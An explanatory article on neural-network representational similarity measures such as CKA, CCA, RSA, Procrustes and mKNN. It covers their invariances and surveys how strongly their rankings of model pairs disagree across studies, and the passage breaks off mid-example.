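# Why similarity measures rank the same pairs of neural networks differently

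## What do the measures compute, and when do two of them disagree?

A neural network passes an input, such as an image or a sentence, through a series of layers to produce an output. Each layer consists of units called neurons, and each neuron produces a number, its activation, for every input. Two networks can compute the same outputs in different ways, so researchers compare activations as well as outputs. They want to know whether networks that start from different random settings learn the same things, whether larger networks are more alike, and which networks resemble a brain.

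A similarity measure turns the activations of two networks into one number. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2025) define 53 measures in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, some of which compare outputs instead. They warn that different measures of internal similarity can give materially different results on the same pair of models. The eight measures below are among the common ones.

### Two tables of activations

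To compare two networks, we give both the same $n$ inputs and pick one layer in each. The activations of the layer from the first network form a table $X$ with $n$ rows, one per input, and $p$ columns, one per neuron. The second network gives a table $Y$ with $n$ rows and $q$ columns. Each table is called a representation. Row 5 of $X$ and row 5 of $Y$ belong to the same input, but column 5 of $X$ has no particular relation to column 5 of $Y$, because neurons come in arbitrary order and the layers may differ in width. Subtracting one table from the other would therefore be meaningless, so every measure has to compare them without assuming that their columns match.

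"The same inputs" need not be identical. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) compared vision models with language models by giving the vision models images and the language models their captions, so each row stands for an image–caption pair. A language model produces separate activations for each token (a word or piece of a word), so they averaged these to get one row per caption.

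Two preprocessing steps are common. Centring subtracts each column's average over the $n$ inputs, so that a neuron with high activations on every input doesn't make two networks look similar for that reason alone. Scaling divides the whole table by its Frobenius norm $\lVert X\rVert_F$, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, take both steps before computing any measure. In the formulas below, $X$ and $Y$ are centred, and $p$ is the smaller of their widths.

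### Measures that match neurons or directions

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) takes a weighted sum of the neurons in $X$ and a weighted sum of the neurons in $Y$, and chooses the weights so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. That correlation is $\rho_1$. The procedure then repeats with new sums that must be uncorrelated with the earlier ones, until there are $p$ correlations. Mean CCA is their average:

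$$\text{mean CCA} = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\rho_i$$

This measure shows how much of the same information the two layers carry, up to a linear recombination of neurons. It weights every direction equally, even one along which the activations hardly vary.

Two variants change that. SVCCA (singular vector CCA), which Raghu and colleagues proposed in 2017, first reduces each table to its largest principal components, the directions of greatest variation, keeping enough of them to cover usually 99 percent of the variance. If $\tilde X$ and $\tilde Y$ are the reduced tables,

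$$\text{SVCCA}(X,Y) = \text{mean CCA}(\tilde X,\tilde Y)$$

The idea is that the discarded directions are mostly noise. PWCCA (projection-weighted CCA), from Morcos and colleagues in 2018, keeps all the directions and weights them:

$$\text{PWCCA} = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i\rho_i}{\sum_i \alpha_i},\qquad \alpha_i=\sum_j \lvert\langle h_i,x_j\rangle\rvert$$

Here $h_i$ is the $i$-th weighted sum of neurons in $X$, and $x_j$ is the column for neuron $j$. A correlation gets more weight if its direction resembles the activations of the neurons in $X$. Since these weights come from $X$ alone, swapping the two networks changes the score.

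Linear predictivity is ordinary regression from one network to the other. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, write the version that predicts $X$ from $Y$ as

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\min_B \lVert X-YB\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X\rVert_F^2}$$

This is the share of the variance in $X$ that the best linear map $B$ recovers from $Y$. It is closely related to PWCCA. The same paper shows that $R^2$ is a weighted average of the squared canonical correlations, where the weights are squared inner products rather than the absolute values used in PWCCA. Neuroscientists tend to use a version that guards against overfitting. *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (Bo, Soni and colleagues, 2024) fits a ridge regression, which penalises large weights, then correlates predicted with actual activations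 on held-out inputs and averages over the two directions of prediction.

Procrustes allows far less freedom than regression. It permits only a rotation or reflection $Q$ of one table before measuring what distance remains:

$$d(X,Y)=\min_{Q^\top Q=I}\lVert XQ-Y\rVert_F=\sqrt{2-2\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_*}$$

The second form holds when both tables have Frobenius norm 1, and it also works when the two layers differ in width. Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. The Procrustes distance is the gap that remains after one cloud of points is turned to match the other as closely as possible. Because 0 means a perfect match, its ranking must be reversed before it is compared with the others. Ding and colleagues report $d^2$, which lies between 0 and 2. Bo and colleagues report $1-d$, which can go as low as about $-0.41$.

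### Measures that compare relations among inputs

The other way to avoid the column problem is to compare inputs with each other inside each network, then compare the resulting matrices. For $X$, this matrix is the $n \times n$ matrix $K=XX^\top$, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the inner product of the activations for inputs $i$ and $j$. For $Y$, it is $L=YY^\top$. $K$ and $L$ have the same shape even when the layers have different widths.

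Linear CKA (centred kernel alignment), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced for comparing networks, is the cosine between these two tables:

$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\langle K,L\rangle}{\lVert K\rVert_F\,\lVert L\rVert_F}=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

It is high when pairs of inputs that have large inner products in one network also have them in the other. The right-hand form computes the same number from neurons by summing the squared inner products between every neuron of one network and every neuron of the other, then normalising.

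RSA (representational similarity analysis) came out of neuroscience, where Kriegeskorte and colleagues proposed it in 2008. It starts from a table of dissimilarities, $D_X$ or $D_Y$, takes the $n(n-1)/2$ entries below the diagonal as a list $v$, and correlates the two lists:

$$\text{RSA}=\text{corr}\big(v(D_X),\,v(D_Y)\big)$$

RSA measures how well two networks agree about which inputs are far apart. It is a general procedure in which both the distance and the comparison method can vary. Kriegeskorte and colleagues built the distance tables from Pearson correlations between activation patterns and compared the tables by Spearman correlation. Bo and colleagues use Kendall's rank correlation for the comparison. The tables can also be built from Euclidean distances.

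mKNN (mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap) discards most of the table. For input $i$, let $N_X(i)$ be the set of its $k$ nearest neighbours in the first network and $N_Y(i)$ the set in the second. Then

$$\text{mKNN}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\lvert N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)\rvert}{k}$$

An mKNN score of 1 means that every input has the same $k$ nearest neighbours in both networks, and 0 means that no input has any neighbours in common between the two. Huh and colleagues used $k=10$ with about a thousand inputs. mKNN is a local measure because it uses distances only to identify each input's nearest neighbours. CKA, RSA and Procrustes are global because every pair of inputs affects the score. Huh and colleagues wanted a local measure because the precise similarity between very different things, such as an orange and Bill Gates in their example, may not be critical.

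### What each measure ignores

Suppose someone rotates all the activations of a layer. Inner products and distances between inputs stay the same, so the CKA score stays the same too. An invariance is a change of this kind. Formally, as Klabunde and colleagues define it, a measure $m$ is invariant to a family of changes $T$ if

$$m(X,Y)=m(\varphi(X),\psi(Y))\quad\text{for all }\varphi,\psi\in T$$

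where each network may undergo its own change. Four families matter here. An invertible linear map replaces $X$ by $XA$, with $A$ any invertible matrix, and so can stretch some directions and shrink others. A rotation or reflection replaces $X$ by $XQ$ with $Q^\top Q=I$; reordering the neurons is a special case. Uniform scaling multiplies every activation by the same positive number. A shift adds a constant to each neuron. Rotations and uniform scalings are themselves invertible linear maps, so a measure that ignores all invertible maps ignores those as well.

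| Measure | Invertible linear maps | Rotations and reflections | Uniform scaling | Shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | ignored | ignored | ignored | ignored |
| SVCCA | only if the retained directions stay the same | ignored | ignored | ignored |
| PWCCA | not ignored | not ignored | ignored | ignored |
| Linear predictivity ($R^2$) | ignored in the predicting network only | ignored | ignored | ignored |
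| Procrustes, centred and scaled | not ignored | ignored | ignored | ignored |
| Procrustes, raw | not ignored | ignored | not ignored | not ignored |
| Linear CKA | not ignored | ignored | ignored | ignored |
| RSA, Euclidean distances and Spearman correlation | not ignored | ignored | ignored | ignored |
| mKNN, cosine similarity | not ignored | ignored | ignored | only if centred first |

Several entries depend on details that a paper may mention only in an appendix. The two rows for Procrustes differ only in how the activations are prepared. RSA loses its invariance to rotations when it uses Pearson correlations between activation patterns, as in the original recipe. Ridge regression loses the invariance listed for the predicting network, because its penalty depends on how large the activations are along each direction. For mKNN, Huh and colleagues first scale each input's activations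 to length 1, so distance and cosine give the same nearest neighbours, but shifting the activations before scaling can change which inputs are neighbours.

Measures with different entries in this table can order the same networks differently by construction, though identical entries do not guarantee agreement.

### Why scores do not compare and rankings do

The same pair of networks can have a CKA of 0.8 and an mKNN of 0.2. For example, both networks might sort the inputs into the same well-separated groups of 51 but arrange the inputs within each group in unrelated ways. With $k=10$, each input's ten nearest neighbours come from the same 50 candidates in both networks, so on average two of the ten match by chance and mKNN is about 0.2. CKA also includes pairs of inputs from different groups, on which the networks agree. If this shared part makes up four fifths of the sum of squares in each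 centred table of inner products, and the remainders have nothing in common, CKA is 0.8.

Even a single score is hard to interpret. Klabunde and colleagues point out that a cosine of 0.95 looks nearly perfect but corresponds to an angle of 18 degrees. Their survey includes a neighbour measure that divides the number of shared neighbours by the size of the union of the two sets instead of by $k$. For an input with five shared neighbours out of ten, this measure gives 0.33 and mKNN gives 0.5. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) adds that absolute mKNN scores depend on the measure's settings, how the activations are extracted and the evaluation data. The highest score that Huh and colleagues found between a vision and a language model was 0.16, and they left open whether this was strong or weak alignment.

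Unrelated networks get different baseline scores on different measures. Their expected mKNN over $m$ inputs is $k/(m-1)$, whereas their expected CKA grows with the effective dimension of the layers, as *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) proposes rescaling scores against random pairings of the inputs so that the measures share a zero point. Even after rescaling, an increase from 0.3 to 0.4 does not necessarily mean the same thing on two measures.

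Rankings avoid most of this. Squaring every CKA score would change all the numbers and leave the order of the pairs alone. So the usual question is whether two measures place a fixed set of network pairs in the same order, and the usual answer is a Spearman correlation, which runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for exactly reversed ones. (A chance level that varies from pair to pair can still disturb the order itself.)

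Take four networks, A to D, which form six pairs, with invented scores:

| Pair | CKA | CKA rank | mKNN | mKNN rank | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 0.92 | 1 | 0.21 | 2 | 1 |
| A–C | 0.85 | 2 | 0.12 | 5 | 9 |
| B–C | 0.80 | 3 | 0.18 | 3 | 0 |
| C–D | 0.70 | 4 | 0.24 | 1 | 9 |
| A–D | 0.60 | 5 | 0.14 | 4 | 1 |
| B–D | 0.55 | 6 | 0.09 | 6 | 0 |

The squared rank differences add up to 20. With $N=6$ pairs and no ties, the correlation is

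$$r_s = 1-\frac{6\sum d_i^2}{N(N^2-1)} = 1-\frac{6\times 20}{6\times 35}\approx 0.43$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of pair $i$. Both measures put B–D last and A–B near the top. They part ways over C–D, the closest pair by mKNN and only the fourth closest by CKA.

The standard p-value formula is unreliable for the 0.43 correlation because it assumes that the six pairs are independent, but they come from only four networks, each of which appears in three pairs. If D came from a failed training run, A–D, B–D and C–D would probably all score low on both measures, and that one network would raise the correlation. The Mantel test is a better check. It shuffles the names of the networks in one measure's results, recomputes the correlation each time, and counts how often the result is at least as high as the real one. Four networks allow only 24 namings, so the p-value cannot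 be lower than about 0.04.

Huh and colleagues computed Spearman correlations between measures over 78 vision models, found most measures highly correlated, and reported p-values below $10^{-104}$. The 78 models form 3,003 pairs, but these pairs are not independent because they share models. The models are also alike, since 49 of them are ResNet-18 networks trained with one type of objective on different image collections. The correlations are informative as descriptions of that set, but the p-values add almost nothing.

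### Four things to disagree about

The oldest dispute is about which layers match. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer image classifier from different random starting points. For each layer in one copy, they used each measure to pick the most similar layer in another copy, and counted the pick as correct if the two layers were at the same depth. Linear CKA was correct 99.3 percent of the time, linear regression 45.4 percent, PWCCA 11.1 percent and mean CCA 1.4 percent. Guessing would be correct roughly 10 percent of the time. The measures differed much less on Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, where all of them did reasonably well.

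Measures can also disagree about which models are closest to each other, and so group them into different families. Bo and colleagues compared 19 vision models and found that Procrustes clearly separated trained networks from untrained ones, while linear predictivity did not noticeably separate the models by either training or architecture.

The claim that networks converge depends on similarity rising with scale, and measures disagree on how clearly it does. Huh and colleagues report that their first attempts with CKA showed only a very weak trend, even among models of the same type. They had a fair reason to prefer a local measure, but they chose mKNN only after those attempts. With mKNN, more capable language models came out as more similar to vision models. However, *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) finds that this trend weakens strongly when the set of image–text pairs grows from 1,024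 to about a million.

Measures can also disagree about which model is most like a brain. Here one of the two tables holds recordings of neural activity, and researchers rank models by their similarity to it. Much theory depends on such rankings. For example, Schrimpf and colleagues found in 2021 that the models best at predicting the next word were also best at explaining human neural data, and concluded that the brain's language regions are tuned for prediction. Bo and colleagues object that such inferences are only as reliable as the measure used. They cite Cloos and colleagues, who optimised synthetic data to resemble brain recordings and obtained high scores on both linear predictivity and CKA even when the data did not encode the variables the task required.

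## How strongly do the rankings disagree in practice?

Researchers have found average correlations between the rankings of two measures as low as 0.35 and as high as 0.97. The correlation depends heavily on the networks and inputs they chose, so a statement such as "CKA and Procrustes agree" doesn't carry over to other studies.

### Matching layers across copies of a network

One of the widest gaps between measures dates from 2019, in the layer-matching test by Kornblith and colleagues. The full results include several variants of the same measures:

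| Measure | Correct matches (%) |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3 |
| CKA with a Gaussian kernel, wide | 99.3 |
| CKA with a Gaussian kernel, medium | 99.1 |
| CKA with a Gaussian kernel, narrow | 80.6 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 |
| Linear CKA without its denominator | 22.2 |
| SVCCA, squared correlations | 15.1 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 |
| CCA, squared correlations | 10.6 |
| SVCCA | 9.9 |
| Mean CCA | 1.4 |

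Small changes to a formula matter here as much as the choice between families of measures. Leaving out the denominator of CKA cuts its matching accuracy from 99.3 to 22.2 percent. CKA can also be used with a Gaussian kernel, which replaces each inner product with a number that shrinks as two inputs move apart. If the number shrinks so quickly that only close neighbours count, CKA finds almost a fifth fewer matches.

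Mean CCA picks the right layer much less often than the 10 percent expected from guessing, so it must systematically favor certain wrong layers. Averaging the squared correlations instead raises CCA to chance level. SVCCA did not reveal the layer structure at any of the cut-offs tested for how much variance to keep.

The test checks only which layer comes first in each ranking. It assumes that the right answer is the layer at the same depth, which is reasonable for copies of one architecture. The result also comes from small convolutional networks. CCA with squared correlations did no better than chance on them, but on Transformers it and CKA with a Gaussian kernel were the two best measures.

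### Eleven language models and four measures

Klabunde, Ben Amor and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models*, studied the same question in eleven openly available language models with about 7 billion parameters each, including Llama, Falcon, GPT-J and OPT. They gave every model the same prompts and kept only the last layer's activations at the last token. This gives one row of activations per prompt, even though different models split text into different tokens.

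One set of prompts came from Winogrande, a test of common sense in which a model fills a blank in a sentence with one of two options. The other came from HumanEval, a collection of programming problems. The researchers compared the models with four measures:

- Procrustes
- aligned cosine similarity, which first finds the best rotation and then averages the cosine between the two networks' activations for each input
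- the norm of the difference between two tables of pairwise cosine similarities
- neighbour overlap, divided by the size of the union of the two sets of neighbours

They prepared the activations so that all four measures ignore rotations, reflections and uniform scaling.

On Winogrande, the average Spearman correlation between measures was 0.35. On HumanEval it was 0.65.

Falcon is an example of what 0.35 means in practice. It was unusually far from the other models on Winogrande when measured by Procrustes or neighbour overlap. It stood out much less on the two cosine-based measures, where GPT-J and OPT looked like the outliers instead. Falcon is in ten of the 55 pairs formed by the eleven models, so disagreement about Falcon alone affects almost a fifth of the ranking. Someone who wanted to know whether a finding about Llama was likely to hold for Falcon would reach a different conclusion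 with Procrustes or neighbour overlap than with the cosine-based measures.

The disagreement extends beyond these four measures. Klabunde and colleagues repeated the analysis with measures that also ignore shifts, adding RSA and CKA, and again found that the patterns differed between measures.

The rise from 0.35 to 0.65 is harder to interpret because the set of models changed along with the prompts. For HumanEval, the team added two models specialised for code, CodeLlama and CodeLlama-Python, and the Python version was generally dissimilar to the others. One such outlier alone can raise the correlation between measures. Both datasets also had fewer prompts than the last layer has neurons. The researchers point out that this may cause Procrustes and aligned cosine similarity to overfit, which would inflate their scores.

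### Recent studies with much higher agreement

Two studies from 2026 report rankings that agree far more closely. *How much does the map of science depend on the embedding model?* (Treny Ortega, 2026) compared ten models that turn the title and abstract of a scientific paper into a vector. Maps of science use these vectors to position papers, so the choice of model can change the map. The study used 500,000 publications, divided into 130 groups by discipline and five-year period.

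Within each group, Treny Ortega ranked the 45 pairs formed by ten models by CKA (corrected for its upward bias in finite samples), by Procrustes and by the rank correlation of distances, which is a form of RSA. On average, the CKA ranking correlated at 0.891 with the Procrustes ranking and at 0.881 with the RSA ranking. Rankings of the pairs by overall structure and by shared nearest neighbours, a local measure, correlated at 0.920, so global and local measures do not necessarily disagree.

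The measures largely agree on the order of the pairs, including which two models are most alike, even though the models differ greatly. When the search covered one discipline and period, two models shared on average only 30.3 percent of a paper's 25 nearest neighbours, or about eight papers. In a search over 400,000 papers from all disciplines, the share was 17.5 percent.

Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, ranked models by their similarity to a fixed target instead of to each other. This is like ranking models by their similarity to a brain, but the target is better understood. The researchers used a table of distances between vowels, based on the two vocal tract resonances that largely determine which vowel a listener hears. Software can estimate both resonances from a recording without using any of the models being compared, so the table is independent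 of them. The researchers computed these tables for 15 languages and scored how well 27 representations of speech reproduced them.

Sixteen of the 27 are serious candidates: eight pre-trained speech and audio models, four codecs (networks that compress sound) and four sets of acoustic features computed without learning. The other eleven are controls. Nine are networks with random weights, and two are versions of an image model that received pictures of the sound. The table gives the rank correlation between measures for different parts of this pool.

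| Measures | All 27 | Without the controls | Without the controls, English only |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA and CKA | 0.969 | 0.868 | 0.856 |
| RSA and Procrustes | 0.967 | 0.909 | 0.635 |
| CKA and Procrustes | 0.944 | 0.779 | 0.785 |

The three measures look nearly interchangeable when the controls are included, but agreement falls for every pair of measures when they are removed. CKA then ranks one codec and a model trained on music higher than the other measures do, and a speech model trained on transcripts lower. The results without the controls are the ones that matter, because we already know that a trained speech model beats random weights. However, the size of the drop is uncertain. Without the controls, the 95 percent interval for agreement between RSA and CKA runs from 0.62 to 0.96.

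The three measures do agree that the pre-trained models match the vowel distances more closely than simple spectral features do. As a share of the distance between an untrained network and a perfect match, the gap is 9.4 percent for RSA, 8.7 percent for CKA and 6.7 percent for Procrustes.

The choice of measure has been a bigger problem when networks are compared with brain recordings. Soni and colleagues reported in 2024 that switching between measures such as linear predictivity and RSA changes which network layer appears to correspond to which brain area, and which networks appear most brain-like.

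### Why the pool of models matters so much

In the vowel study, the controls are easy to recognise. Typical RSA scores are 0.50 for random weights and 0.33 for the image model, but between 0.76 and 0.90 for the groups of serious candidates. Any sensible measure will rank the candidates above the controls. The 27 representations allow 351 pairwise comparisons, and 176 of these are between a candidate and a control, so about half of the order is easy to get right.

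We can work out how much agreement this alone would produce. Suppose that two measures both put the 16 candidates above the 11 controls, but order each group at random. For a group of $n$ items in random order, the expected sum of squared rank differences is $n(n^2-1)/6$. This gives 680 for the candidates and 220 for the controls, so the expected correlation over all 27 is

$$r_s = 1-\frac{6\times(680+220)}{27\times(27^2-1)}\approx 0.73$$

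In such a pool, the correlation could be 0.73 even if the measures agreed only that the controls are bad. The observed correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 are well above that, so the measures also agree within the groups, but less closely than these correlations imply.

The same thing happens in less extreme pools. Treat each measure's score as the sum of a part that both measures share, with variance $\sigma^2$, and a part specific to that measure, with variance $\tau^2$. If these parts are independent, the correlation between the two measures is

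$$r=\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\tau^2}$$

Adding very different models to the pool stretches the range of scores. That increases $\sigma^2$ and may leave $\tau^2$ much as it was, so $r$ goes up. Removing them has the opposite effect. For $r$ to fall from 0.97 to 0.87, it is enough for $\sigma^2$ to shrink to about a fifth of its former size, even if each measure works exactly as before. (The formula is for ordinary correlations, but rank correlations behave in much the same way.)

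An unusual model raises the correlation between two measures only if both place it at the extreme. Falcon lowered the correlation because two measures set it apart and two did not. The same effect may explain why Bo and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.58 between measures. Their pool included untrained networks, which Procrustes set apart but linear predictivity did not.

Differences between the model pools probably explain part of the gap between 0.35 and 0.89. The eleven language models on Winogrande were all about the same size, and none was instruction-tuned. The ten models in the maps-of-science study were more mixed. Six were trained to place similar texts close together, while the other four, including the original BERT, had learned to represent words in context. If pairs of the same kind are much more alike than mixed pairs, every measure will detect that contrast.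 Treny Ortega also had far more inputs than Klabunde and colleagues, so the pools are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

### Do the measures sort models into the same families?

Some researchers care less about the full order than about whether related models end up together. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Measures*, tested this on 35 image models from six families, which differ in architecture and in whether the training used labels. They compared RSA, Procrustes, linear predictivity and soft matching, which pairs up individual neurons of the two networks and allows a neuron to divide its weight among several partners. For each measure, they checked whether pairs from the same family scored higher than pairs from different families:

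| Measure | d′ | Silhouette | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | 3.95 | 0.56 | 0.926 |
| Soft matching | 3.59 | 0.29 | 0.899 |
| Procrustes | 3.03 | 0.21 | 0.898 |
| Linear predictivity | 2.02 | 0.13 | 0.814 |

Here d′ is the difference between the average same-family score and the average different-family score, divided by their typical spread. The silhouette compares each model's distance to its own family with its distance to another family, on a scale from −1 to 1. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen same-family pair ranks above a randomly chosen different-family pair, so 0.5 is chance level.

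The AUC is the most useful column for comparing rankings because it depends only on the order of the pairs. The other two can change when someone rescales the scores, for example by squaring them. By AUC, RSA puts a same-family pair below a different-family pair about 7 times in 100, and linear predictivity about 19 times. Soft matching and Procrustes have nearly the same AUC, although their d′ values clearly differ.

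Linear predictivity comes last in every column, but it separates the families to some extent. Bo and colleagues judged it more harshly. By convention, a d′ above 2 counts as strong discrimination.

The table is not a reliable ranking of the measures by quality, because the test assumes that models from one family should resemble each other more than they resemble models from other families. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that models from different families may have converged, in which case a measure that separates them is missing a real similarity. Similar AUCs also don't imply similar rankings, since two measures could both reach 0.9 and still order the pairs within each family in opposite ways.

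### Changing the inputs also changes the order

In the 2023 study of language models, the patterns of similarities on Winogrande and HumanEval had an average correlation of only 0.34. So changing the prompts reordered the pairs about as much as changing the measure did. For instance, GPT-J had a Procrustes score close to those of the other models on Winogrande but was clearly dissimilar on HumanEval's programming problems. Klabunde and colleagues had expected some of this, because the models had seen different amounts of code in training.

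A much larger study of image models found more stability. Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, computed linear CKA for all pairs of 64 models on 23 datasets, from everyday photographs to satellite images and medical scans. They correlated the scores on each dataset with those on every other dataset, and the average correlation was 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124.

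Similarity scores shift a good deal between datasets, but the order of the pairs mostly stays the same. A correlation of 0.756 is therefore compatible with the paper's conclusion that similarities "rarely transfer from one dataset to another". The order is least stable among pairs with a middling average similarity, whose scores changed more across datasets than those of pairs with a very high or very low average.

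How consistent the ranking is across datasets also depends on the models and images. Similarities were most consistent among models trained without labels, and least consistent between models trained on labelled images and models trained on image–text pairs. Datasets of varied everyday images produced similar rankings, while aircraft photographs and two medical datasets produced rankings that matched those from almost no other dataset.

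The figures of 0.34 and 0.756 are not directly comparable. The first is a Spearman correlation from eleven similar language models and four measures. The second is a Pearson correlation, which uses the scores rather than their ranks, from 64 varied image models and one measure. Switching from common-sense sentences to programming problems is also a large change, perhaps closer to switching from photographs to medical scans than from one photo collection to another. Even so, 0.34 is more than three standard deviations below the average for image models. A ranking of language models from one set of prompts is weak evidence about their ranking on another.

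Khaous and Wisniewski put the two effects side by side. English has 28 vowel categories in their data, so they could draw many random subsets and check how far the ranking of the 16 candidates depended on the draw:

| What changes | Rank correlation between the two orders |
|---|---|
| The choice of 20 vowels | 0.921 |
| The choice of 14 vowels | 0.838 |
| RSA replaced by Procrustes | 0.635 |
| The choice of 5 vowels | 0.313 |

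Replacing RSA with Procrustes changes the ranking of models more than drawing a different set of vowels does when there are 14 or more vowels, but less when there are five. Five vowels give only ten pairwise distances, which is very little to rank models by, but Spanish has only five vowel categories in this dataset.

The paper's subtitle, "What you compare beats how you compare it", is true of rankings only for small sets. It better fits the size of the differences between models. The gap between a pre-trained speech model and a set of spectral features was only about 0.055, but it differed by 0.146 on average between two random sets of five English vowels.

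The text each model is given about an item also matters. Treny Ortega gave the ten science models the titles of papers without the abstracts. By CKA, this changed a model's representation about as much as replacing the model with another one. The score fell short of 1 by 0.366 when the abstracts were removed and by 0.370 when the model was replaced. Removing only the titles made a difference of just 0.027.

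### Choices inside a single measure

One such choice is the distance used in RSA. When Khaous and Wisniewski switched between Euclidean and cosine distance, the two rankings of all 27 representations correlated at 0.929. RSA and CKA correlated at 0.969 over the same pool, so switching the distance within RSA changed the ranking at least as much as replacing RSA with CKA did, though the uncertainty intervals overlap. The pool includes the controls, and agreement among the other representations alone may well be lower.

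Other conclusions depended more on the choice of vowel distance. When the 15 languages were ranked by how well the models' representations matched each distance, the two rankings correlated at only 0.432. The study also tested whether RSA scores rise faster than CKA scores as the number of vowels grows. In four of the five settings, the choice of distance determined whether the slopes showed a statistically clear difference.

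For Procrustes, the corresponding choice is the projection rank, the small number of dimensions to which Khaous and Wisniewski first projected both tables. Going from rank 2 to rank 10 changed the gap between pre-trained models and spectral features by 4.2 percent of the distance between an untrained network and a perfect match. The interval around that estimate includes zero, so the projection rank may not matter for this gap. It did affect how Procrustes scores changed with the number of vowels. Khaous and Wisniewski had predicted that this trend would hold after controlling for projection rank, but it reversed sign at rank 2.

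Measures can also differ in how much weight they give to nearby inputs. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) introduced a version of RSA that can focus on close neighbours. It ranks all the distances once, then computes the correlation using only pairs in which one input is among the other's $k$ nearest neighbours in at least one of the two models. When $k$ is large enough to include every pair, the score equals ordinary RSA.

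Two small artificial examples show how much a local score and ordinary RSA can disagree. In the first, the points within each of five clusters were arranged identically in both representations, but the clusters were in different places. The local score was 1.00 and ordinary RSA was 0.14. In the second, the clusters were in the same places, but the points within each had traded positions. The local score was −0.16 and ordinary RSA was 0.93.

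Real models resembled the second example. Ordinary RSA on web text averaged about 0.53 over all pairs of 16 language models, from BERT to Llama and Mistral. The average dropped to 0.31 when each sentence's neighbourhood covered a fifth of the dataset, and to about 0.10 when it covered half a percent. Part of this drop may come from the narrower range of distances within small neighbourhoods, which lowers a correlation among inputs just as a narrow pool of models lowers one among models. So the models probably agree less about close neighbours, but perhaps not by as much as the drop to 0.10 suggests.

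These are averages over pairs of models, so they don't show whether the local and global versions would rank the pairs differently. In the maps-of-science study, the rankings of pairs were very similar even though neighbour overlap was low.

Measures seem to agree more about averages than about individual pairs. Wu and Khosla gave one model a sentence and the other an altered version of it, then checked how far the similarity fell for four kinds of alteration. RSA, Procrustes and linear predictivity all showed by far the largest fall for changes in logical scope, such as replacing "nobody" with "a person". For these changes, the average RSA similarity fell from 0.43 to 0.18. Ciernik and colleagues likewise found that linear CKA, RSA and a local version of CKA correlated highly after each pair's similarity was averaged over datasets.

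Averaging doesn't remove every disagreement. Wu and Khosla also compared sentences that shared their surrounding context. The models' RSA score was almost as high for these sentences as for unrelated ones (0.46 against 0.48), but their Procrustes and linear predictivity scores were much lower for the sentences with shared context.

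## Which disagreements follow from what each measure ignores?

Some disagreements between measures follow from their formulas, so they would remain even with unlimited inputs and no noise. Two measures can rank the same pairs in opposite orders without either being wrong.

Measures with different invariances will rank some pairs of networks differently. Suppose one measure ignores a certain kind of change, such as a rotation, and another doesn't. If network Y is network X after a large change of this kind, the first measure gives X–Y a perfect score and the second gives it a low one. Suppose also that a third network, Z, is X with a slight alteration that the first measure does detect. The first measure then ranks X–Y above X–Z, because only X–Y has a perfect score. The second ranks X–Z higher, provided that slight alterations have little effect on it. How often real networks differ in these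 ways has to be determined from data.

### From reordering neurons to any linear map

Every reordering of neurons is a rotation or reflection, and every rotation or reflection is an invertible linear map, so we can order the measures from strict to loose by how many of these changes they ignore. Soft matching and one-to-one matching, which pairs each neuron in one network with a single neuron in the other, are the strictest. Procrustes, linear CKA and RSA with Euclidean distances come next, followed by linear predictivity and then mean CCA, the loosest.

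One-to-one matching, as Klabunde and colleagues describe it, is Procrustes with fewer permitted maps. It minimises the same distance, but only over reorderings $P$. Every reordering is also a permitted $Q$ in Procrustes, so

$$\min_{P}\lVert XP-Y\rVert_F\;\ge\;\min_{Q^\top Q=I}\lVert XQ-Y\rVert_F$$

Procrustes never gives a larger distance than one-to-one matching for the same pair, but the two measures can still rank two pairs in opposite orders. Let $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$ be three uncorrelated patterns of activation across the inputs, each centred and of length 1. The neurons of X follow $u_1$ and $u_2$. Those of Y follow $(u_1+u_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(u_1-u_2)/\sqrt2$, which makes Y a rotated and reflected copy of X. Those of Z follow $u_1$ and $0.8u_2+0.6u_3$. Each pair's score is the inner product of the two scaled tables after the best alignment, so 1 is a perfect match. One-to-one matching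 gives 0.71 for X–Y and 0.90 for X–Z, while Procrustes gives 1.00 for X–Y and 0.90 for X–Z.

Tests of how well measures separate families of image models show the same order from strict to loose. In Wu and colleagues' test, separation fell at each step from soft matching to Procrustes to linear predictivity. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) adds the CCA family to a similar comparison and reports separation (d′) of 2.96 for Procrustes, 2.09 for linear predictivity, 1.55 for PWCCA and 1.02 for SVCCA. The paper suggests that the information a linear map can extract may be more consistent across families than the geometry. If so, a loose measure's low d′ reflects a similarity between the models rather than a defect in the measure.

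### The same directions at different strengths

The best-known disagreement, between CCA and CKA, comes from how the two treat strength. Take three networks with two neurons each, built from the same patterns $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$:

- Network A has $u_1$ at strength 1 and $u_2$ at strength 0.1.
- Network B has $u_1$ at strength 0.1 and $u_2$ at strength 1.
- Network C has $u_1$ at strength 1 and $u_3$ at strength 0.1.

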